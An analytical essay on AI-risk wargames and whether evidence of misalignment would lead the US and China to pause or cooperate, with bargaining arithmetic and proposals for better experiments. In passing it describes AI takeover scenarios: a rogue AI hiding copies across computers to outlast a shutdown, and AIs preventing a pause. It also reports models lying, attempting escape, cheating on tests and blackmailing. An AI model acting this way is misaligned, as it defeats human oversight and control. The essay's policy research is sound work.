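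A numerical example shows how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose control of a future with advanced AI is worth 100 points, which the two countries can divide however they like, and an AI takeover leaves both with nothing. A joint pause removes the risk of takeover. Without a pause, the chance of takeover is 30%, and if there is no takeover, the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race.

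If talks fail, an American government that believes in the danger expects 0.7 × 0.9 × 100, or 63 points, while one that ignores the danger expects 90. China expects 7 points if it believes in the danger and 10 if it doesn't. Each side will reject any deal that gives it less than it expects if talks fail, so the two can bargain only over the points left after subtracting both sides' expectations from 100.

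| Who believes in the danger | US expects without a deal | China expects without a deal | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| Only the United States | 63 | 10 | 27 |
| Only China | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Neither | 90 | 10 | 0 |

If r is the chance of takeover and w is the leader's chance of winning the race if there is no takeover, the room for a deal is 100 × r × w when only the leader is alarmed and 100 × r × (1 − w) when only the follower is. With these figures (w = 0.9), alarm in Washington, the leader, creates nine times as much room for a deal as the same alarm in Beijing.

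Delays, inspections and the possibility of cheating all make a pause less valuable, and together they could easily eliminate a margin of three points and rule out any agreement. China would also have to settle for between 7 and 10 points, which is very close to the American dominance that it considered unacceptable in the China-led run. The US-led pause had a margin of 27 points, so it could remain acceptable despite considerable drawbacks and mistrust.

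Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively and pushed harder for a deal early on, though he agreed its position was difficult. In the example, reducing the American chance of winning from 90% to 60% would increase the room for a deal from 3 points to 12, even if Washington still ignored the danger. China might do this by catching up or by threatening to destroy the American lead. But threats are dangerous, and in Intelligence Rising, attacks on a rival's project generally made the ending worse.

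Force also has unpredictable effects on bargaining power. In the China-led run, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's monthly chip production was then larger relative to what was left, so control of the island mattered more. The strikes could therefore have given both countries a new reason to fight, even though they seemed to slow the race.

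China would have gained more by convincing Washington of the 30% risk than by making threats. If the American players had believed in that risk, the room for a deal would have grown from 3 points to 30. But the tests hadn't caught the AI's power-seeking, and the run began only about nine months before superintelligence. Each turn covered one to three months, which left between three and nine turns to find the evidence, persuade a sceptical rival and negotiate.

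In both runs, the set-up made the government alarmed from the start, rather than leaving players to react to evidence during the game. The runs therefore show what an alarmed government might achieve, but not whether evidence of misalignment would alarm one. The US-led run also assumed that the government wanted an international pause, which makes its success less surprising. The AI's goals may also have differed between the runs, and a more cooperative AI could have made the US government's task easier.

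A government can also fail to respond to a warning about misalignment. In the November 2024 run, the company's safety staff raised their worries, and Mowshowitz largely gave them what they insisted on. Mowshowitz's side then tried to take concerns about alignment to the player acting as President Trump, the only person who could have called Beijing about them, but that player was distracted by geopolitics and didn't respond.

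### A shutdown that took months

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, the AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger recalls a run in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that Krueger calls it "the biggest warning shot we could hope for". In response, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers.

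They took a few months to do this properly. By then a highly intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers in different places. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They thought the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power, whether by hacking, manipulating people or some method they hadn't considered.

This is the clearest case in the published accounts of an unmistakable warning leading to an international shutdown. It supports the hope that governments would act together if an AI openly turned on them. But Krueger doesn't describe how the governments reached agreement or what China did, so it is unclear whether rivals overcame their mistrust or each wanted a shutdown to protect itself, which would have required little trust.

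The defeat is also less certain than the shutdown, because the players predicted the AI's return to power rather than acting it out. An AI confined to a few computers would have far less computing power than before, and governments that had just unplugged the world's servers would be looking for it. Krueger's players evidently thought that superior intelligence would outweigh these disadvantages, but another group might have judged that people still had a good chance.

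Their pessimism is easier to understand when several copies of the AI are hiding. Krueger has argued elsewhere that people can't stop a loose AI from taking over or improving itself unless they find or contain every copy. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of ten hidden copies, they have about a 60% chance of finding them all. With 50 copies, the chance falls to about 8%. A shutdown that takes months gives the AI time to make more copies and hide them better, so it may fail even if every government cooperates fully.

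The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. They acted as if they had plenty of time to build AIs that they understood and could control. Krueger asks whether beating a rogue superintelligence would mean racing to hand power to other AIs, and whether people would then have to keep racing forever in case another one was hiding somewhere. He cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that aligned AIs could fight for control as effectively as rogue ones, so the result would depend on which side had more resources. Having aligned AIs to fight with would require people to have solved alignment already. Krueger thinks it is safer to keep exercising restraint, which lets people take their time at each step.

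The Washington run is therefore an argument for the AI-enabled defences that the Robot Insurgency players wanted, but it also shows why such defences are risky. After one AI has gone rogue, a government has good reason to doubt its other AIs, especially those trained in similar ways. If the government keeps them running, they could help defeat the rogue AI or join it.

The November 2024 run also ended with a pause. Mowshowitz says it was not strict enough to work by that stage, and he thinks the AIs would presumably have prevented one that was. People survived because the AIs' goal, which was set by a dice roll, was close to true morality. Mowshowitz thinks misaligned AIs are far more likely in such a scenario and would have made the game end badly. Someone who knew only that the game ended well could easily conclude that the late pause had succeeded.

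These runs suggest that waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it. A government that waits for proof strong enough to persuade everyone may reach an agreement too late for it to be useful.

Governments could gain time by preparing before the evidence arrives. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo describe writing a new scenario in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, much of which did not yet exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed their own policy priorities.

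## Does fear of falling behind outweigh the warning?

Robot Insurgency players turned to China once they knew that a rogue AI had killed people. In Two Moonshots, another two-hour RAND exercise, no AI has hurt anyone, and the crisis is China's attempt to build AGI first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players disagreed about how to respond. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some American advantage for an entente with Beijing, an understanding that stops short of an alliance.

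Predd and colleagues don't say how many players took each side, so it is unclear which fear was stronger overall. But the split suggests that players' existing views of the danger largely determined what they wanted to do about China.

### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a crash programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. RAND ran the scenario six times, which would mean roughly 60 to 96 people at the series' usual ten to 16 players a run.

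Neither turn contains a warning sign, so some players evidently worried about safety without seeing an AI misbehave. The exercise may still have prompted them, because RAND writes the courses of action that players in this series discuss, and an entente could have been one of these. The main findings include no proposal for a pause or for shared safety research, although an entente might have covered both. They therefore contain no argument that led players to reject a pause. The closest is the judgment that falling behind China was the greater threat.

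Players who wanted to speed up US AI development were better placed to get their way than those who wanted an entente with China. Players often advocated capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they also thought the government could give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Washington could do all of this alone, whereas an entente needs Beijing's agreement. If each government independently had a 50% chance of favouring an entente, both would favour it only 25% of the time.

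Players also had to decide how far to believe claims about AI progress. A $200 billion budget is evidence that China intends to build AGI, but it doesn't establish that China can do so in a year, and a company that wants government support has reason to exaggerate what it has built. Girven lists credible technical verification, rapid analysis of AI threats and the ability to act quickly among the needs that emerged across the six runs. The expertise needed for verification would also help officials judge a report of misalignment. Without it, they would depend on the company, which would weaken its request for support by admitting that its AI might be unsafe.

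The risk players would accept depended partly on how valuable they thought it was to build AGI first. Those who expected AGI to give its first builder an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures give officials a chance to object, so bypassing them could remove the stage at which a safety warning might have had some effect.

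In RAND's model of the race by Abraham and colleagues, restraint gets easier as the gap in value between finishing first and second narrows. If officials believed the loser would soon catch up, the gap in the earlier example might fall from 100 to 40. Restraint would then hold if the harm from the danger exceeded 10, rather than 25. Evidence that a lead wouldn't last could therefore help restraint as much as a warning of a much greater danger. The Two Moonshots players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first-mover advantage would last.

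The contrast with Robot Insurgency is suggestive, but the scenarios differ in more than which threat comes first. Smith and colleagues gave their players a confirmed culprit and an emergency that China shared, while the Two Moonshots players had only claims to assess. Girven said RAND would report on other scenarios in the series after Two Moonshots, including Cyber Surprise.

### When a rival seems about to win

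A government that fears falling behind may also consider stopping the leader by force. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what happens if either the United States or China believes the other is on the verge of superintelligence. He proposes a combination of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* offers a framework of the factors that could push a state to attack, either to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to its rival.

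RAND has also built a game, Breakwater, about the instability of this rivalry. According to Abby Doll's publications page at RAND, the overview and initial observations, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, date from 2026.

In any game about instability, it matters whether the players can lose to an unsafe AI as well as to each other. Suppose a state would lose 60 points if its rival dominated it, 100 in an AI catastrophe, and 70 if it attacked, which would certainly stop the rival's project. If the rival's AI is safe, the state does better to wait and lose 60 points than to attack and lose 70. If the state is warned that the AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss from waiting rises to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 100, or 72 points, which makes attacking slightly better.

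The same warning could make peace more attractive if the leader responded by halting its project in a way the other state could check. A game that scored only technological progress and military strength would miss both effects, and its rules would give players no reason to care about misalignment. Changing the payoffs can reverse a result, as happened when Root added misalignment to a model dominated by sabotage.

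### Why players might discount a warning

A government can receive a genuine warning and still give it little weight, most obviously because the danger is uncertain while the rival's progress seems clear. Players have acted in a similar way. Teams in the Paris game of Intelligence Rising kept racing despite the moderator's warning, and in Two Moonshots, players who worried more about China than about humanity favoured acceleration.

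An official can take the evidence seriously and still choose to race. Suppose a safety test has flagged an AI, and building on that AI carries a 40% chance of catastrophe if the test is right and 5% if it is a false alarm. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that the test is right will put the overall risk at 15.5%. In the worked example in section two, racing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, until the risk passes 20%. The official would have to put the chance that the test is right at about 43% before there was no longer anything to gain by racing while the rival held back.

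But the rival's progress may be as uncertain as the evidence of misalignment. The Two Moonshots players had to question China's timetable too, and some still treated China as the more urgent threat. They may have thought underestimating China would be the worse mistake, or officials and defence analysts may find a foreign rival more familiar than a misaligned AI. Better evidence of misalignment would do little to address either reason.

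A rival's warning may also be a ploy. Suspicion would be strongest when the state giving the warning is behind, since a pause would stop the leader from pulling further ahead and might let the follower catch up in secret. The accounts of Intelligence Rising, Robot Insurgency and the AI Futures runs don't describe any team rejecting a rival's report of misalignment as a trick, so for AI this reason for refusing to cooperate is only theoretical. In the AI Futures run with an alarmed China, the American players refused a deal because they were indifferent to the risk, not because they thought China was lying.

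Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organise, which was not about a misaligned AI. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If a government suddenly isolated its data centres and put its cyberdefence units on alert because its own AI had misbehaved, a rival could easily think it was preparing for combat too.

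A developer may accept that its AI is flawed but assume it can fix the flaw without stopping development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, think this confidence is misplaced. Their *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) compares AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed all three crew members. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a silver-plated copper wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. NASA later sent seven Apollo craft to land on the Moon, and six succeeded. AI developers can't trace misbehaviour to its cause in this way, so they retrain the AI until the behaviour becomes rare.

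Retraining can make an AI's misbehaviour too rare for tests to detect reliably without eliminating it. Suppose an AI deceives its users in one task out of 100, and retraining reduces this to one in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would find about ten cases before retraining, but would have a 90% chance of finding none afterwards. If the AI then performs a million tasks a day, it will still deceive people in about 100 of them. The developer can truthfully report that its tests no longer find the problem, so the government has little reason to give up a lead because of it.

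In Intelligence Rising, teams rushed for safety technologies late in the game, which suggests they thought they could deal with the danger while continuing toward deployment. But they were responding to a general risk, since nobody had shown them a particular fault in their AI.

A government might treat the warning as a reason to race harder, because it trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds AGI first and 30% if its rival does. If the rival is certain to finish, standing aside leaves a 30% risk. A race that each side is equally likely to win would seem to cut this to 20%. But if rushing adds 15 percentage points to the risk of each project, the risk from racing is 35%, higher than from standing aside. If the rival also believes that it is the safer of the two, at least one government is wrong.

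Some have argued that a state might race because it believes its rival is too careless to be allowed to win, but this has not been observed. The closest observed behaviour, which starts from the same belief, is China's attacks on careless American projects in some runs of Intelligence Rising. A government that holds this belief may be more alarmed by evidence of misalignment in its rival's AI than in its own, and less willing to trust a promise to slow down.

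The last reason is that people get used to AI incidents. RAND (2026) warned in a July paper that damaging incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build AI agents into complex systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect each slightly more serious escape attempt by an AI to seem like old news, until one succeeds.

Harmless incidents can reassure even a careful official. Suppose an official considers two theories equally likely. In one, people can always contain a misbehaving AI. In the other, each incident has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. After five harmless incidents, the official should lower the probability of the second theory from 50% to about 25%. This reasoning works if all the incidents involve equally capable AIs. But if the danger begins only above some level of capability, incidents involving weaker AIs would end harmlessly under either theory, and would provide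 almost no evidence about what a stronger AI could do.

The exercises barely test whether governments get used to incidents. A RAND game has two turns, which is too short for that to happen. Intelligence Rising covers more time, and governments' early attention to safety faded in some runs, but players had only two actions a round, so they may have lacked actions to spare rather than become complacent.

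Frequent incidents could also give a government a selfish reason for caution. RAND's July paper divides national competition over AI into five races, including races to develop AGI, gain military power from AI and adopt it across the economy. It argues that the value of AI depends on its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A government that accepts this would want safer AI even if its rival promised nothing, although it might still race to build the most capable system.

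### Would a plain incident change what governments do?

Yudkowsky and Soares think there may never be an AI incident too clear to explain away, though people who hope a shared danger will restrain rivals often count on one. They say that in about 2010 people sometimes argued the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen AI models do both in tests, as well as cheat on coding problems and attempt blackmail, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the world did not take this seriously. The models misbehaved only some of the time and in contrived settings, and developers had an incentive to play down the evidence, even to themselves.

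Their deeper argument is that danger may not grow in proportion to capability, so AIs that are still too weak to do serious harm may never behave in an unmistakably alarming way. A superintelligence would leave nobody a chance to respond, so any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that the danger had always been bad users and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

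RAND has run an exercise similar to this example, in which participants faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. The capabilities proposed afterwards include monitoring of proliferation, better biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence. These are mainly measures against misuse and disease, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. This is limited evidence for their view, because anyone managing a pandemic would want better surveillance, and monitoring who has dangerous AI could also help enforce limits on it.

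Robot Insurgency is a harder test of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument because the AI agents themselves were at fault, so players could not blame a terrorist. The players took the warning seriously enough to want to work with China. But in every run, some of them also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence, much like the companies Yudkowsky and Soares imagine making similar demands after a pandemic.

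Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a future AI disaster with COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more lethal or infectious. Researchers still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest research. Few scientists do this work, and the two believe its benefits have been negligible. As of August 2025 it continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding it.

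COVID-19 is good evidence that governments may not ban the suspected cause of an enormous disaster, but weaker evidence of how they would respond if the cause were clear. Nobody has established that a laboratory was responsible, so opponents of a ban on gain-of-function research could always dispute the premise. It would be harder to dispute an AI's own records showing it disabling its controls. But governments would give up far less by stopping gain-of-function research than by stopping AI development, and they still didn't stop it.

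Sudden events can change government policy. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, note that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions across the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's plan to focus on China. In each case, officials could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the worst results. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive and think some ideas that now seem infeasible will look obvious in hindsight.

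Chorev and Predd's examples show that a shock can overturn a policy, but not that it leads rivals to cooperate. The invasion of Ukraine, for instance, ended an attempt at "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow. They want Washington to prepare both to reduce AI's risks and to strengthen American competitiveness, and a frightening incident could help either cause.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence. They note that the United States responded to September 11 partly by toppling the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. People who wanted a ban could use an AI disaster the same way, but only if they were already in governments around the world with plans ready. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Chorev and Predd less than it first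 appears, since both pairs think that governments can change course and that their response to a shock depends heavily on what officials have prepared.

Several exercises fit this view. In the US-led AI Futures run, the American government wanted a pause from the start and got one. Clear evidence also moved the governments in Krueger's Washington run, but they had no plan that worked fast enough.

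RAND's two scenarios test fear of misaligned AI and fear of falling behind separately. Robot Insurgency includes an unmistakable incident but no Chinese lead, while in Two Moonshots China is pursuing AGI and no incident occurs. A more revealing exercise would combine an incident with Chinese competition while the AI was still contained. RAND could keep the $200 billion Chinese programme in the first turn, then have the American company report in the second that its new AI had sabotaged a safety test. Players would have to decide whether to stop the AI that might keep them ahead, and a second team playing China would have to decide whether to believe the American team.

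## How much can these exercises prove?

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China, and no team in 43 runs of Intelligence Rising delayed its most advanced AI. Neither result is decisive, because four runs is a small sample, the 43 runs are effectively fewer, and neither exercise had a comparison group that received no warning.

### What the counts allow

Suppose groups like RAND's have a fixed chance of calling for cooperation once they learn that an AI is to blame. If that chance were 47%, four cooperative runs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A record of four out of four therefore rules out only rates below 47% at one-sided 95% confidence, so groups that cooperate about half the time could have produced it. Ten out of ten would raise the lower bound to 74%. Running one scenario ten times is feasible, since Shenk and colleagues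 did so with Viral Uplift.

No team delayed in 43 games of Intelligence Rising. If teams delay with probability p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁴³, which falls to 5% when p is 6.7%. This result would put the true rate below about 7% if the games were independent and every deploying team had the choice to delay, but neither condition holds. Facilitators offered the choice in almost all games, not all of them. The same three people ran every game, passed lessons to one another and found most of their players by word of mouth.

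A standard correction for runs that share a facilitator divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per facilitator and ρ measures how closely those runs resemble one another. Each facilitator led about 18 runs on average, including joint ones. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 43 runs count as about 16 independent runs, and the ceiling on the rate of delay rises to 17%. The ceiling is 16% when counting only the 17 runs for which a facilitator filled in a form. Delay was rare in this game by any of these figures.

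In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues added a "policy tree" to the game, based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. They also left the games that used it out of the 43. Players with policies laid out in front of them might have held back more often.

### Which way the biases push

Most people who volunteer to play out an AI catastrophe already take the idea seriously, so they should respond to a warning more readily than the average minister would. This strengthens the Intelligence Rising result, because if players familiar with AI safety won't wait, less worried people probably won't either. But it weakens the Robot Insurgency result, since Smith and colleagues chose analysts for their familiarity with AI and invited some officials because they had shown an interest in it.

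Exercises can also understate the effect of a warning if the players are already worried about AI. If 55% of such groups would cooperate without a warning and 60% with one, the warning would seem to have almost no effect, even though it might have raised a sceptical cabinet's chance of cooperating from 10% to 40%.

The same people designed and ran Intelligence Rising, judged what players' moves achieved, and wrote the study. They acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions. Two of their design choices probably reduce cooperation. They made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts, which leaves little time to negotiate, and they had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. (They later found the pace of AI progress surprisingly accurate.) On the other hand, a facilitator who asks whether a team would like to wait is hinting that it should, which probably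 leads to more delays.

An exercise's rules affect its result at least as much as the person applying them does. A team in Intelligence Rising that waits may finish without a win, whereas a Robot Insurgency player who recommends calling Beijing loses nothing. League and Dawson (2026) add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action that is absent from real decisions. Waiting is the dullest move, so this bias makes players less likely to pause. But contacting China is an action, so in Robot Insurgency the same bias makes them more likely to cooperate.

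It is harder to say which way Western players distort the Chinese side. Of the 35 games of Intelligence Rising that were not fully remote, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, one in Singapore and none in China. A player in London might make the Chinese government more obliging or more sinister than it is, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a confident portrayal is accurate. RAND avoided this problem by having no Chinese team, but that pushes measured cooperation up, because real cooperation needs both governments to agree and nobody in the exercise can refuse on China's behalf.

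Low stakes can also bias the results in either direction. Players can't lose a city or an election, so it is easier for them to gamble on an unsafe AI, but also to give up a national lead. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that official nuclear doctrine overstates how willing states are to use the weapons, and mention anecdotal signs that wargames overstate it too. If players also exaggerate their resolve in an AI race, real leaders would be somewhat more cautious than the players.

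A further problem is that accounts of only a few of the AI Futures runs have been published. Say there were 30 runs, and six ended in cooperation. If participants write up one in three of the cooperative runs and one in 12 of the others, readers will see two of each and conclude that half of all runs end in cooperation, when the true share is 20%. Participants might equally prefer to describe disasters, which would make cooperation look rarer than it was.

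### Why one exercise cannot serve as another's control

Robot Insurgency players had clear evidence of misalignment and turned to China, while Intelligence Rising players had only a general caution and pressed on. The evidence may not explain this difference, because almost everything else differed between the two exercises too.

| Exercise | Evidence of misalignment | When it came | What racing could gain | Chinese team |
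|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | A question about safety in general | Just before deployment | A win | Yes |
| Robot Insurgency | A briefing that rogue AI agents were to blame | After people had died | Nothing in the rules | No |
| Two Moonshots | None | Never | Nothing in the rules, but players feared a Chinese lead | No |
| AI Futures runs | Tests and the AI's own conduct | During the race, or never | Control of the future, if the AI is safe | Yes |

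The exercises also differed in who played and what counted as cooperation. Cooperation meant recommending a request for help in Robot Insurgency and deciding to give up a lead in Intelligence Rising. With so many differences and so few exercises, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of these differences.

Comparing the two turns of Robot Insurgency looks more promising because the same people played both, but other things changed in the second turn besides the evidence of misalignment. The attack had spread, factories were under hostile control, and China had gone from suspect to fellow victim. Players might have wanted Beijing's help just as much against a worldwide terrorist attack, and in the first turn some did want China in a coalition against terrorism. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which makes the runs harder to pool.

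### The missing test

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a proper experiment, though it concerns a faulty weapon. The study put 214 national security experts into 48 teams advising the US President in a crisis near Taiwan. It randomly varied whether teams were told that a new AI-enabled weapon had high or low accuracy, and whether they were told that its crew had high or low training. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese maritime militia, and teams learned, again at random, that China wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

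China's posture changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The lack of a detectable effect is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that news about an AI's reliability will restrain rivals, but it is weak evidence. If the teams were evenly split, each comparison had 24 teams per side, and a test that small would miss a rise from 30% to 60% in a given response nearly half the time. Every team also saw the misfire, so the game can't show what effect the misfire itself had.

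To test whether evidence of misalignment makes rivals cooperate, every group would play the same two-team race under the same rules, and groups would be randomly assigned to see a warning sign of misalignment or not. The groups that don't see one should get some other bad news at the same moment, such as an ordinary power failure at a data centre. Otherwise, the groups that see the warning might cooperate more only because any interruption makes people talk to each other. Players should also have something to lose by stopping the race, or cooperation will require as little sacrifice as it did in Robot Insurgency.

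The designers would vary how clear the warned groups' evidence is. Some groups would see a failed safety test with a known rate of false alarms, and others would see the AI's own records of disabling its controls. The designers would also vary whose AI is at fault, since an American team may react differently to a fault in its own system than to one in China's.

Chinese participants should play China, preferably with former officials among them and with some runs held in China. Chinese and American players may both feel bound to give their government's official line in front of each other, so each player could privately write down, before and after the warning, how likely a catastrophe is and how likely the rival is to pause. If players raised their estimates of catastrophe but not of a pause, and the teams kept racing, that would be good evidence that the obstacle was mistrust of the rival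 rather than disbelief in the warning.

The designers would also have to choose how to measure cooperation before the exercise. They might count a run as cooperative only if both teams stop training the next system and neither secretly resumes before the end. A phone call or a joint statement would not qualify. If they looked at five unrelated measures afterwards and picked the best, they would have a 23% chance of finding a "significant" effect even if the warning had no effect. People who did not design the game should score the outcomes without knowing which groups received the warning.

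If 30% of groups would cooperate without a warning and 60% with one, a test would need about 42 runs in each arm (84 in total) to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual two-sided 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% versus 45%, would take about 163 runs in each arm.

Testing clarity and ownership as well would require relatively few extra groups. The designers could give 42 groups no warning and divide another 84 equally among the four combinations of clear or ambiguous evidence and American or Chinese AI. Comparisons of clear with ambiguous evidence, and of American with Chinese AI, would each still have 42 groups on either side. However, 126 groups would be too few to establish whether clarity matters more when the AI is Chinese.

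The 52 RAND runs that Girven counted by October 2025 average about six per scenario. Six runs in each arm would be far too few. Even if five warned groups cooperated and only one unwarned group did, the difference would not reach the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test). A study of 84 runs is still within reach. At RAND's average of about 27 player-hours a run, it would take some 2,300 hours of players' time, and *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has now run hundreds of simulations. Recruiting enough Chinese participants would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

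### Could language models play instead?

Language models can play hundreds of games in hours, so researchers have begun to use them as players. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L (2026) ran dozens of games in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each played their own company in a race. Each game had three turns, each representing a year. News of a breakthrough in alignment seemed to encourage openness, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to build up resources. Games in which the players used private messages scored higher for shared prosperity.

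This is a proof of concept and doesn't yet test how players respond to warnings. None of its four sample scenarios includes a sign of misalignment. The players choose from seven moves, which include buying computing power and lobbying but not a pause or an inspection. Nobody plays either government. A jury of Claude, GPT and Gemini models awards the scores, so models from three of the four competing companies are also judges. Giving alignment more weight in the scoring made the players more restrained in acquiring chips.

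League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The states made some demonstrations of nuclear weapons but avoided war. The researchers then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third case, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict became nuclear.

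The results were very different in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. Panda and Reddie report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games, and suspect that models learn escalation from a literature full of threats and deterrence. League and Dawson think the cause may be the goals a game sets, but they ran each case only a few times, and they also let their models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. This is a problem for a test of misalignment, because telling a model to "win the race" or to "keep the country safe" might determine the outcome before any warning arrives.

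Running more games would not settle how much these exercises can prove. If one model cooperates in 700 games out of 1,000, the margin of error is about three percentage points, but that figure applies only to that model under one set of instructions. League and Dawson compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Their models also tended to repeat historical events. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the war. A model trained on *AI 2027* might likewise reproduce its plot.

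Direct comparisons with people are not encouraging either. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. With three to six options for each decision, random guessing would match 17% to 33% of the time. The models' explanations leaned heavily towards cooperation and stability, so exercises with models might make a warning look more effective than it would be with people. A model could differ from students and still resemble a president, but nobody has shown this.

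Lamparth and colleagues tested older models on their Taiwan game and found that simulated team discussions kept up a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the study closest to the AI race itself, models played companies choosing between slow, safe development and faster, riskier development. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the game's state or miscalculate expected payoffs. Their policies were often extreme and varied from model to model, so an average across models may not describe any of them.

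Models could still help design the human test. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Some attacked far more often than others, but changes to the game, such as adding more players, affected each model's choices in similar ways. A pilot with several models might therefore show which version of a warning is worth trying on people, even if it can't predict how many people will cooperate.

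*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining simulated answers with real human data and correcting statistically for the gap between them. How far this reduces the number of human runs depends on how well the model predicts which human groups will cooperate. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with the real outcomes, an ideal correction would cut the 42 runs per arm to about 21. With a correlation of 0.3, it would still take 38. A model that predicts the same behavior for pacifists and sociopaths will probably have a correlation closer to 0.3.

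League and Dawson give one argument for studying AI players that holds even if the players don't resemble people. Leaders may soon use AI advisers when making decisions, and what those advisers recommend after a warning would then matter in its own right.

### What a few runs are good for

The case for human exercises is that they can reveal flaws in a plan. One run may be enough for that, whereas researchers need many comparable runs to learn how often governments would cooperate. If a third of all groups would think of a particular obstacle, there is an 80% chance that it comes up at least once in four runs, and a 98% chance in ten. The four Robot Insurgency runs are therefore a poor measure of willingness to cooperate, but quite a good way to find obstacles to it.

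Players found that they lacked a prepared channel to Beijing and a quick way to establish whose AI had attacked. They also could not agree on some questions, such as whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines. A government can act on these findings without knowing how likely the scenario is. Panda and Reddie think much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, so they consider the discussion afterwards essential. If a player says, "I believed the warning, but I didn't think they would stop," the designers learn what to vary in the next exercise.

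In later runs, Smith and colleagues may let players attribute the attack quickly, or give them a finished plan to criticise. If RAND gave only some groups, chosen at random, the ability to attribute the attack quickly, it could test whether faster attribution brings earlier cooperation. It could use most of the same setup to test the effect of a warning.

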